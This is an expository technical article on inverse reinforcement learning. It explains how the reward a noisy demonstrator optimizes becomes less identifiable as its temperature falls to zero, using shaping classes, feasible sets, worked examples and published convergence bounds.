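# How reward identifiability is lost as a Boltzmann demonstrator becomes deterministic

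## Rewards, policies and the temperature of a noisy demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An observer watches a demonstrator, such as a driver, a doctor or an animal, and looks for a reward function that makes sense of the observed behavior. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and looks for behavior that earns as much reward as possible.

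Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people who build robots or train language models often find it hard to specify a reward and much easier to demonstrate the behavior they want. An inferred reward can also be used in a setting different from the one where the demonstrations took place. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a system that has to work on city streets. Other researchers want to know the demonstrator's preferences themselves. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this last purpose is the most demanding, because the inferred reward must match the demonstrator's own and not merely lead to similar actions.

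The main obstacle to inferring a reward from behavior is that many different rewards usually fit the same behavior. How many depends on how the demonstrator errs. If the demonstrator always picks the best action, an observer learns which action is best but not how much better it is than the others. The observer can learn that margin too if the demonstrator errs at random and makes worse errors less often. The amount of randomness is usually called the temperature, and the subject here is how the observer's knowledge changes as the temperature falls to zero.

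### States, values and gaps

The standard setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a). A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

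Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. Skalse and Abate show that this makes no difference within one environment, because averaging such a reward over the possible next states gives an r(s,a) with the same values. The two rewards can have different values once the transition probabilities change.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent who starts in s and follows the policy can expect. The Q-value is the same quantity for an agent who takes action a first and follows the policy from then on:

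Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. A star marks the best values that any policy can reach. They are the only solution of the Bellman equations

V⋆(s) = max over a of Q⋆(s,a),

Q⋆(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′).

An action is optimal in s if it attains the maximum, and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions. When two actions tie, there are many optimal policies, but V⋆ and Q⋆ remain unique.

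The optimal advantage of an action is Q⋆(s,a) − V⋆(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. With the sign reversed it becomes the gap:

Δ(s,a) = V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s,a).

The gap is the value the agent loses by taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) uses Δ alone for the smallest nonzero gap anywhere in the process.

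### What it means to identify a reward

The observer knows the states, the actions, P and γ, and sees the demonstrator's choices. With unlimited data from every state, the observer knows the policy exactly. To infer the reward from the policy, the observer also needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat the behavioral model as a function from rewards to policies. If two rewards produce the same policy, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The larger the set of rewards that produce the same policy, the less identifiable the reward is.

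That group never shrinks to a single reward. Take any function v of the state and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

This change is called potential shaping. Substituting r′ into the Bellman equations shows that Q⋆(s,a) rises by v(s) for every action in s. The gaps therefore don't change, and neither does the behavior of any demonstrator described below. In a one-off choice, with no later states, shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every option. For example, a person has the same reasons to choose one prize over another whether the prizes are worth 2, 1 and 0.5 or 102, 101 and 100.5. A reward therefore counts as identifiable if unlimited data determine it up to potential shaping. In a one-off choice, this means that the data determine the gaps.

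### Optimal and noisy demonstrators

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe the behavioral models that dominate the literature. The oldest and simplest assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so π(a|s) is positive only for actions that maximize Q⋆(s,a). If several actions tie, the model doesn't specify how often the demonstrator chooses each one.

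A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and the better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp(Q⋆(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q⋆(s,b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b and τ > 0 is the temperature, in units of reward. Dividing the probability of an action by the probability of an optimal one cancels the sum and leaves

π(a|s) / π(best|s) = exp(−Δ(s,a)/τ).

The odds of a mistake thus fall exponentially with the value it loses. The values in the formula assume optimal behavior afterwards, so the demonstrator weighs each action as if it will make no further mistakes, even though the same odds apply at the next step.

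The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator has no such blind spot. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: zero for a certain choice, and log n for an even choice among n actions. This demonstrator picks the policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of

r(s,a) + τ × (entropy of the choice in s),

and so gains something from keeping choices open. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the solution. It has the same exponential form, with "soft" values in place of the optimal ones:

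π(a|s) = exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))/τ),

Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′),

V_soft(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q_soft(s,b)/τ).

The last line replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version that is always at least as large.

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) explains that Boltzmann choice favors entropy only at the current step, while the entropy objective also favors actions that lead to states where the agent can act randomly later. Suppose action X leads to a state with a single option worth 1, action Y leads to a state with two options worth 1 each, and the process then ends. The optimal values of X and Y are equal, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each half the time. The soft value of the state after X is 1, and that of the state after Y is 1 + τ log 2. The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator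 therefore prefers Y, with odds of 2^γ to 1, or about 1.87 to 1 when γ = 0.9.

Skalse and Abate suggest a human counterpart, a traveler who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections because a missed connection would lose more time than the faster route saves. They present the entropy term as only a rough model of this caution.

In a one-off choice there is no later randomness to take into account, and the two noisy models coincide.

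A demonstrator can look noisy without making mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from a model used in economics, in which a random shock adds to the utility of each action at each step. The shocks are assumed to be independent and to follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with scale τ. The agent knows the current shocks and chooses the best action given them. An observer who cannot see the shocks sees random choices, with exactly the same probabilities as those of the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator. Under this interpretation, the temperature is the typical size of the influences on the demonstrator that the observer cannot see.

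The same letter can stand for the temperature in one paper and its inverse in another. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature in a formula where raising β makes the policy less random. They also use τ for the transition probabilities, as do Skalse and colleagues. Below, τ is always the temperature and P is the transition probabilities.

| Work | Exponent in the policy | Temperature τ equals |
|---|---|---|
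| Skalse and colleagues, both noisy models | βQ | 1/β |
| Skalse and Abate, Boltzmann-rational | βQ | 1/β |
| Skalse and Abate, maximum causal entropy | Q/α | α |
| Lazzati and Metelli, Boltzmann-rational | Q/β | β |
| Lazzati and Metelli, maximum causal entropy | Q/λ | λ |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, maximum causal entropy | Q/β | β |
| Belomestny and colleagues, maximum causal entropy | Q/λ | λ |

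Skalse and colleagues prove that, for both noisy models, the exact policy at a known temperature determines r(s,a) up to potential shaping, whereas an optimal policy is consistent with a much larger class of rewards.

### Temperature and the scale of the reward

Neither noisy demonstrator responds to the reward and the temperature separately. Multiply every reward by a positive number c. The Bellman equations then multiply every Q⋆ by c as well, and if τ also grows by the factor c, the ratio Q⋆/τ does not move. The same holds for the soft values, because

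cτ log Σ exp(cQ_soft/(cτ)) = c × τ log Σ exp(Q_soft/τ),

so that c times the old soft values solve the new equations. In both models, behavior depends on the reward only through r/τ.

Authors routinely use this fact to remove the temperature from their formulas. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) leaves it out because rescaling the reward can always absorb it. Hao and colleagues set the temperature of the demonstrator's environment to 1 by measuring rewards in units of that temperature, so any temperature they assume for the new environment is meaningful only relative to the demonstrator's.

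Dividing a demonstrator's temperature τ by ten has the same effect on behavior as multiplying all its rewards by ten. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a nearly deterministic demonstrator is a very careful person with mild preferences or a careless person with very strong ones. If the observer does not know τ, they can recover only the ratios between gaps, not the overall scale of the reward.

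It also follows that a temperature is low only relative to the gaps in question, and one process can contain gaps of very different sizes. Suppose τ = 0.1 and an action in one state has a gap of 10. The odds of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator taking it over the best action are exp(−100), so it effectively never does. In another state, an action with a gap of 0.01 has odds of exp(−0.1), or about 0.9, so the demonstrator takes it almost as often as the best one. At the same temperature, the demonstrator's choice between the two actions is nearly deterministic in the first state and nearly random in the second.

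### A choice among three actions

A single choice illustrates most of what matters. A demonstrator chooses once among actions A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0.5. A is best, B has a gap of 1 and C has a gap of 1.5. Because the choice has no later consequences, the optimal values equal the rewards, and both noisy models give the same probabilities.

At τ = 1 the three exponentials are exp(2) ≈ 7.39, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65. They add up to about 11.76, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.63 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.14 for C. At τ = 0.1 the odds of B against A are exp(−10) and those of C against A are exp(−15), so the demonstrator takes B about 4.5 times in 100,000 and C about 3 times in 10 million.

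| Temperature τ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.0000003 |
| 0 (optimal) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who knows τ and the exact probabilities can recover the gaps by inverting the formula. The gap of B is τ × log(π(A)/π(B)), and this comes to 1 both at τ = 1, where it is log(0.63/0.23), and at τ = 0.1, where it is 0.1 × log(0.99995/0.000045). The gap of C is 1.5 at both temperatures. If the observer did not know τ, the first row of the table would fit gaps of 10 and 15 at temperature 10 just as well as gaps of 1 and 1.5 at temperature 1.

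At τ = 0, the calculation cannot recover the reward gaps, because the demonstrator would choose A every time whether B's reward were 1.99 or −1,000. Yet the last two rows of the table describe almost the same behavior, since a demonstrator at τ = 0.1 departs from A only about once in 22,000 choices. Why does such a small difference in behavior determine whether the gaps can be recovered fully or not at all, and how much can an observer learn about them from a finite number of choices?

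## Which rewards explain a noisy policy and which explain an optimal one

An observer who knows a demonstrator's exact policy and behavioral model can work out which rewards fit. If the demonstrator is noisy, these rewards are determined except for one arbitrary number per state. If the demonstrator is optimal, there is also an arbitrary positive number for each suboptimal action in each state.

### Rewards that fit a noisy policy

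Take a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with a known temperature τ > 0. The logarithm of its policy, multiplied by τ, is

τ log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s).

Replacing Q_soft with its definition and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V_soft(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′).

The observer knows the first term but not V_soft. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy places no restriction on V_soft at all. For any function v of the state, the reward

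r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces exactly the policy π, and its soft value function is v.

To check this, insert the reward into the equation for the soft value, with v as the value of the next state. The terms for the next state cancel, which leaves

τ log Σ exp((τ log π(b|s) + v(s))/τ) = v(s) + τ log Σ π(b|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation. Cao and colleagues also show that no other function does. Let h be the difference between another solution and v. In the state where h is largest, the equation implies that h is at most γ times its own largest value. Since γ is less than 1, that value cannot be positive. The same argument in the state where h is smallest shows that h cannot be negative, so h is zero everywhere.

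The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s). This reward penalizes every action, and rare actions more heavily. Every state then has a soft value of zero, so the demonstrator has no reason to plan ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many estimation methods tacitly assume this when they take an action's probability to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This reward fits the policy, but so does the reward for every other choice of v.

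If two rewards fit the same maximum-causal-entropy policy, the term τ log π(a|s) cancels from their difference, so they differ only by potential shaping, with the difference between their value functions as the potential. The rewards that fit the policy therefore form exactly one shaping class, the set of all rewards that differ from a given one by potential shaping.

The calculation for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is similar. The most probable action in a state is always an optimal one, so the observer can find every gap by comparing probabilities:

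Δ(s,a) = −τ log(π(a|s) / max π(b|s)),

where the maximum runs over all actions b. Combining this with the Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = τ log(π(a|s) / max π(b|s)) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Lazzati and Metelli write the set of compatible rewards in this form, with v again free. Adding γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) to both sides shows that any v works. The right-hand side becomes v(s) plus a logarithm that is zero for the most probable action and at most zero for the others. Its maximum over actions is v(s), so v solves the Bellman equation and must be V⋆.

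The compatible rewards again form one shaping class. Skalse and colleagues prove this differently, by showing that the policy determines the optimal advantages and that two rewards with the same optimal advantages can differ only by shaping. If rewards may depend on the next state, their theorem also allows S′-redistribution, which is any change that preserves the average reward over next states. This has no counterpart for r(s,a), which doesn't depend on the next state.

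Both noisy models thus leave the same rewards indistinguishable to an observer, but a particular policy can imply a different shaping class under each. In the earlier process, action X leads to one later option and action Y to two. Suppose the demonstrator chooses evenly between X and Y, and evenly between the two options after Y. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the routes through X and Y are worth the same, while one who assumes maximum causal entropy concludes that the route through X must earn γτ log 2 more reward to make up for the later choice after Y. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the difference is about 0.62.

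### Rewards that fit an optimal policy

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964, before the noisy models were developed, whether optimal behavior reveals the cost that a controller minimizes. Cao and colleagues restate Kalman's point that, without noise, the observer learns only that the chosen actions maximize the Q-value.

The definition of the gap turns this into an equation. Since Q⋆(s,a) = V⋆(s) − Δ(s,a), the Bellman equation gives

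r(s,a) = V⋆(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′) − Δ(s,a)

for every reward whatsoever. A reward is therefore equivalent to a value for each state together with a gap for each action. An observer who knows only which actions are optimal knows where the gaps are zero, but not how large they are elsewhere. The compatible rewards are

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − g(s,a),

where v is any function of the state, g(s,a) is zero for every optimal action and g(s,a) can be any positive number for every other action. These rewards make up the optimal-action class.

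Every choice of v and g works. Under this reward, taking action a and then collecting v in the next state is worth v(s) − g(s,a). The maximum over actions is v(s), because g is zero for at least one action in each state. So v is the optimal value function and g is the gap.

Skalse and colleagues describe the same class by an inequality:

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≤ v(s),

with equality exactly for the optimal actions. The difference between the two sides is g. They call a change from one such reward to another an optimality-preserving transformation, and prove that an optimal policy determines the reward up to these changes if the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability.

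The condition matters because a demonstrator that always picks the same one of two equally good actions behaves exactly like one that finds the other action worse. Skalse and Abate satisfy the condition by treating an optimal policy as a list of the optimal actions in each state, ignoring how often the demonstrator takes each one. They would not normally expect those frequencies to carry information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues mention a contrived exception, in which the demonstrator encodes the entire reward in the decimal digits of its tie-breaking probability.

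The equations for an optimal demonstrator and a Boltzmann-rational one differ only in g. Observed behavior determines the positive values of g if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, but not if it is optimal.

### The feasible set and the all-zero reward

Much of the literature works with a slightly larger set, which contains all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized this set, and later authors call it the feasible set. Actions that the demonstrator never takes may also be optimal under these rewards, so in the equation above, g(s,a) must be zero wherever π(a|s) is positive but can be zero or positive elsewhere.

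*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where v and g can change from step to step. It adds that the observed policy is the only optimal one if g is strictly positive for every action not taken. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the feasible set as the set of all objectives the demonstrator may be optimizing.

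Ng and Russell's original condition covers rewards that depend only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof. Such a reward is the same for every action in a state and drops out of the comparison between them. The observed action a₁ is therefore optimal if and only if

Σ P(s′|s,a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every action a,

where V is the value function of the observed policy. The inequality allows ties here too.

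The reward that is zero everywhere is always feasible, because all policies tie under it and are therefore optimal. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly and explains that Ng and Russell therefore look for a feasible reward with further desirable properties. The all-zero reward belongs to the optimal-action class only if every action is optimal in every state, so it is ruled out if the observer knows that even one action is worse than another.

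The feasible set still contains a reward that makes every policy optimal after the normalization used in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). The paper describes the set in terms of occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure d(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which it takes action a in state s, so its total discounted reward is Σ r(s,a) d(s,a). A reward is feasible if no other policy has a higher total than the demonstrator's. These conditions are linear in the reward, so the sum of two feasible rewards is feasible, and so is any positive multiple of one. The feasible set is therefore a cone, and it contains the all-zero reward. To fix the scale, the paper considers only rewards whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. This excludes the all-zero reward but still allows a reward that assigns the same positive value to every action in every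 state, which also makes every policy optimal.

Even with ties ruled out, the optimal-action class contains rewards arbitrarily close to zero, because multiplying a reward by a small positive number does not change which actions are optimal. It also contains rewards that merely restate the policy, such as those Cao and colleagues mention, which are positive for the observed action in each state and zero for any other. If the observed action's reward is 1 in every state, then v equals 1/(1 − γ) everywhere and each action not taken has a gap of exactly 1. Cao and colleagues allow any positive reward for the observed action in each state, but in a sequential problem these rewards cannot vary that freely. If the observed action has a reward of 1 in one state and 1,000 in another, a zero-reward action that leads from the first state to the second may be better.

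An observer often cannot know whether the demonstrator takes every optimal action when several are tied. Skalse and colleagues argue that wrongly assuming it does has mild consequences. The observer may think an optimal action is worse than it is, but the inferred reward will not make a bad action optimal. If the observer assumes nothing about the actions the demonstrator doesn't take, even the set of optimal policies remains uncertain. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model of optimal behavior in which the demonstrator sometimes leaves out an optimal action.

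### How many numbers remain free

With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward consists of |S||A| numbers. A shaping class has |S| dimensions, one for the value of v in each state, because different functions v produce different changes in the reward. If two functions produced the same change, their difference u would satisfy u(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s,a) u(s′) in every state, so the largest absolute value of u would be at most γ times itself and therefore zero.

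Cao and colleagues reach the same count by starting from the policy. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy supplies |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. The reward has |S||A| values, so |S| degrees of freedom remain undetermined.

The optimal-action class has the same |S| dimensions plus one for every pair of a state and a non-optimal action. If each state has a single best action, there are |S|(|A| − 1) such pairs, and the total is

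|S| + |S|(|A| − 1) = |S||A|.

When each state has only one optimal action, the optimal-action class has as many dimensions as the space of all rewards, because any entry of a compatible reward can change slightly in either direction without making the reward incompatible. Each additional optimal action in a state removes one dimension. If every action is optimal in every state, there are no gaps between action values left to vary, and the optimal-action class is the shaping class of the all-zero reward.

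Suppose there are two states, each with the actions "stay" and "switch". Let γ = 0.9, and let the demonstrator earn 1 whenever it stays in state 2 and nothing otherwise. The best plan is to switch from state 1 to state 2 and stay there, which makes state 2 worth 10 and state 1 worth 9. Staying in state 1 for one step before switching is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, a gap of 0.9 from the best action. Switching away from state 2 is also worth 8.1, a gap of 1.9.

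The following table compares this reward with two others that have the same optimal policy.

| Reward | Stay in 1 | Switch from 1 | Stay in 2 | Switch from 2 | Gaps of the two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for staying in state 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 and 1.9 |
| Fine each mistake by its gap | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 | 0.9 and 1.9 |
| Pay for the observed action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

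The fines differ from the original reward only by shaping, so a noisy demonstrator behaves identically under both. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with τ = 1 stays in state 1 with odds of exp(−0.9), or about 0.41 to 1, and leaves state 2 with odds of exp(−1.9), or about 0.15 to 1. These odds give two equations for four unknown rewards, so a two-dimensional set of rewards fits them. The odds also rule out the reward in the last row, under which each mistake would have odds of exp(−1), or about 0.37 to 1.

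An optimal demonstrator behaves the same way under all three rewards. The observer can choose any two state values and any two positive gaps, so the set of rewards that explain the policy still has all four dimensions.

In this example, either action can be the only optimal one in a state, or both can be optimal. With two states, this makes nine optimal-action classes:

| Optimal actions | Number of classes | Dimensions of each optimal-action class | Dimensions of each shaping class |
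|---|---|---|---|
| One in each state | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A tie in one state | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A tie in both states | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### The three-action choice as a picture

The choice among A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.5, can be drawn on two axes because shaping does not change the gaps. The horizontal axis shows the gap of B, and the vertical axis shows the gap of C.

An observer who knows a noisy demonstrator's exact policy and temperature can mark a single point, with coordinates 1 and 1.5.

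An observer who knows that A is the only optimal action has to shade the whole quadrant above and to the right of the origin, excluding the axes, because B ties with A where B's gap is zero and C ties with A where C's gap is zero. The feasible set for a demonstrator who always takes A also includes the axes and the origin. The origin represents every reward that is equal for A, B and C, including the all-zero reward.

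| Rewards of A, B and C | Gaps of B and C | Fits the noisy policy | Makes only A optimal | Feasible for "always A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, −1, −1.5 | 1, 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, 1.99, −1,000 | 0.01, 1,002 | no | yes | yes |
| 2, 2, 0.5 | 0, 1.5 | no | no | yes |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | no | no | yes |

In the full space of three rewards, the overall level adds a dimension, so the point becomes a line and the quadrant becomes a solid wedge.

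### What it means for one model to be finer

Skalse and colleagues compare behavioral models by how each model groups rewards that produce the same policy. Each reward belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition. One partition is finer than another, or refines it, if any two rewards that share a group in the first also share a group in the second.

Under both noisy models, the groups are the shaping classes. Each shaping class lies within a single optimal-action class, because shaping preserves every gap and the optimal actions are those with a gap of zero. In the three-action choice, there are seven optimal-action classes, one for each nonempty set of best actions, but infinitely many shaping classes, one for each combination of gaps.

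In practice, refinement means that if an observer can compute one kind of data from another, the computed data cannot be more informative about the reward. An observer of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can find the optimal actions by picking the most probable ones. This method can fail for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, who may choose one of two equally good actions more often than the other. But the observer can still recover the shaping class from the policy and compute the optimal actions from any reward in that class.

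The optimal actions can be calculated from a noisy policy, but not the reverse. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal actions unchanged but doubles the gaps in value between actions, on which the noisy policy depends. A noisy demonstrator is therefore strictly more informative about the reward than an optimal one. Skalse and colleagues find the same contrast between noisy and noiseless comparisons of outcomes.

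The feasible sets do not fit this scheme. The all-zero reward is feasible for every policy, so the sets overlap and do not sort rewards into separate groups. Skalse and colleagues note that this overlap makes feasible sets hard to analyze in their framework.

Skalse and Abate show that a noisy demonstrator's exact policy also determines how the true reward ranks all policies, including bad ones, in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The optimal actions generally do not determine this ranking unless the process has only one state and two actions. In the three-action choice, for example, A is the only optimal action whether the gaps for B and C are 1 and 1.5 or 1.5 and 1, but always taking B is better than always taking C in the first case and worse in the second.

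Skalse and Abate also measure the diameter of each group, which is the largest distance between any two rewards in it. To calculate their standard distance, they remove any difference due to shaping, rescale what remains of each reward to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between the two, which gives a value from 0 to 1. Under a noisy model, every group has a diameter of 0. For an optimal demonstrator, they show that the largest diameter of any group is above 0 in all but the simplest environments, but they do not calculate it.

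In the three-action choice, removing a reward's overall level and scale leaves a direction in a plane. By symmetry, the directions for which A is the only optimal action fill a third of the circle, or 120 degrees. Near one edge of this arc, B is almost as good as A and C is far worse, and near the other edge B and C swap roles. If the distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between their points on the unit circle, a reward and its exact opposite are 1 apart, and the two edges are sin 60°, or about 0.87, apart. Two rewards that agree on the best action can therefore be almost 0.87 apart.

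## How a noisy policy approaches an optimal one as temperature falls

With the reward fixed, a noisy policy approaches an optimal one as the temperature falls. The probability of every suboptimal action falls to zero, at a speed that depends on the action's gap. Only optimal actions remain in the limit, and if there are several, the two noisy demonstrators divide their choices among them differently. An exact noisy policy determines the size of every gap, but the optimal policy it approaches determines only which gaps are zero.

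### How fast the mistakes disappear

By definition, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's odds of choosing a suboptimal action over the best one are exp(−Δ(s,a)/τ), so halving the temperature squares these odds.

The cost of these mistakes follows too. Each time a demonstrator takes action a in state s, it forfeits Δ(s,a). Its total loss of reward compared with an optimal policy is therefore

Σ d(s,a) Δ(s,a),

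where d(s,a) is again the discounted frequency with which it takes a in s. Optimal actions add nothing to this sum. At low temperatures the smallest nonzero gap dominates it, because larger mistakes become rare much faster than they become expensive.

In the choice among A, B and C, with gaps of 1 for B and 1.5 for C, the loss is the probability of B plus 1.5 times the probability of C:

| Temperature τ | Expected loss | exp(−1/τ) | τ log 3 |
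|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.0075 | 0.0067 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.000046 | 0.000045 | 0.11 |

The last column is an older and much weaker upper bound. The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator never gives up more reward than it gains in entropy bonus. That bonus is at most τ log |A| per step, so the total loss is at most τ log |A|/(1 − γ). The argument works for any bounded bonus and ignores the structure of the decision process. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (Smirnova and Dohmatob, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for algorithms that lower the temperature as they run. The error in the computed values shrinks in proportion to the temperature, provided the temperature falls more slowly than the powers of γ.

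A soft value can exceed the optimal value by an amount proportional to τ, such as τ log 2 for a choice between two equal options. But this excess comes from the entropy bonus, and the demonstrator loses no reward by choosing either option.

Müller and Cayci prove that the reward a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator loses shrinks exponentially. They scale values by 1 − γ and divide by the same factor in defining Δ, the smallest nonzero gap, so Δ has the ordinary units of reward. For τ ≤ 1, their bounds have the form

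K₁ τᶜ exp(−Δ/τ) ≤ loss ≤ K₂ τ⁻ᶜ exp(−Δ/τ),

where K₁, K₂ and c depend on the decision process but not on τ, and c is at most log |A|/(1 − γ). The lower bound requires that the demonstrator keep visiting every state, for example because it may start in any of them. The exponent is the same on both sides, so no better exponential rate is possible.

### Why the rate is exponential

The definitions alone are enough to explain the rate. Let W(s) be the amount by which the soft value exceeds the optimal value, in units of τ:

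V_soft(s) = V⋆(s) + τ W(s).

Inserting this into the soft Bellman equations and using Q⋆ = V⋆ − Δ gives

W(s) = log Σ exp(−Δ(s,a)/τ + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′)),

where the outer sum runs over actions, and the policy becomes

π(a|s) = exp(−Δ(s,a)/τ + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′) − W(s)).

W measures the entropy the demonstrator can still collect, after allowing for the reward given up to do so. It is at least zero, because every state has an action with a gap of zero, and at most log |A|/(1 − γ), because each step adds at most log |A|. So the odds of a suboptimal action against an optimal one are exp(−Δ(s,a)/τ) times a factor between |A|^(−γ/(1−γ)) and |A|^(γ/(1−γ)).

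With two actions and γ = 0.9, the factor lies between 1/512 and 512. For an action with a gap of 1, it can make a large difference at τ = 0.1, where exp(−Δ/τ) is about 1/22,000, but it makes little difference at τ = 0.01, where exp(−Δ/τ) is exp(−100). Because the factor's range does not depend on τ, the loss stays within constant multiples of exp(−Δ/τ). The powers of τ in the published bounds come from the method of proof.

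Müller and Cayci derive their bound by treating 1/τ as time. As 1/τ grows, log π(a|s) changes at a rate equal to the advantage of a under the current policy, which is the reward gained or lost by taking a once and then returning to that policy. By the older bound, this advantage differs from −Δ(s,a) by at most a constant times τ. Integrating the rate gives −Δ(s,a)/τ plus an error of order log(1/τ), and taking the exponential turns that error into a factor that is a power of τ.

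Both arguments apply to each action separately. For every action in every state, τ log π(a|s) tends to −Δ(s,a) under either noisy model. The size of a suboptimal action's gap can therefore be recovered from how fast its probability falls to zero, although the limit is zero whatever the size of the gap.

The exponential decline may not start until the temperature is low. Cominetti and San Martín showed in 1994 that the same error eventually falls exponentially in linear programs, which maximize or minimize a linear quantity under linear constraints, but they did not say when. *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) gives a temperature below which the exponential rate is guaranteed. For a one-off choice among n actions, this temperature is Δ/(1 + log n), which is about 0.48 in the three-action choice.

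The number of alternatives matters because many unlikely mistakes can add up. Suppose one action is best and 1,000 others each have a gap of 1. At τ = 0.2, each of the others is only 0.0067 times as likely as the best action, but the demonstrator takes the best action 13% of the time. At τ = 0.1, it does so 96% of the time.

### Exact ties

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses equally valuable actions with equal probability at every temperature. As the temperature falls toward zero, the probability of choosing a suboptimal action approaches zero, so the policy approaches a uniform choice among the optimal actions in each state.

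All optimal policies earn the same reward, so for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator only the entropy bonus can separate them, however small τ is. Müller and Cayci prove that as τ falls to zero, the policy converges to the optimal policy with the greatest causal entropy, which is the expected discounted sum of the entropies of its choices. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues prove the same for finite processes in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and compare this limit with the uniform one.

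In the earlier example, with one option after action X and two after action Y, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes Y half the time. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator takes it with odds of 2^γ to 1, so its probability of taking Y is

p = 2^γ/(1 + 2^γ),

or about 0.65 at γ = 0.9. This is the value of p that maximizes the causal entropy,

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + γ p log 2,

where the last term is the entropy of the choice after Y. The maximum is about 1.053, compared with 1.005 for an even choice. Because every action in the example is optimal, these probabilities hold at every positive temperature as well as in the limit.

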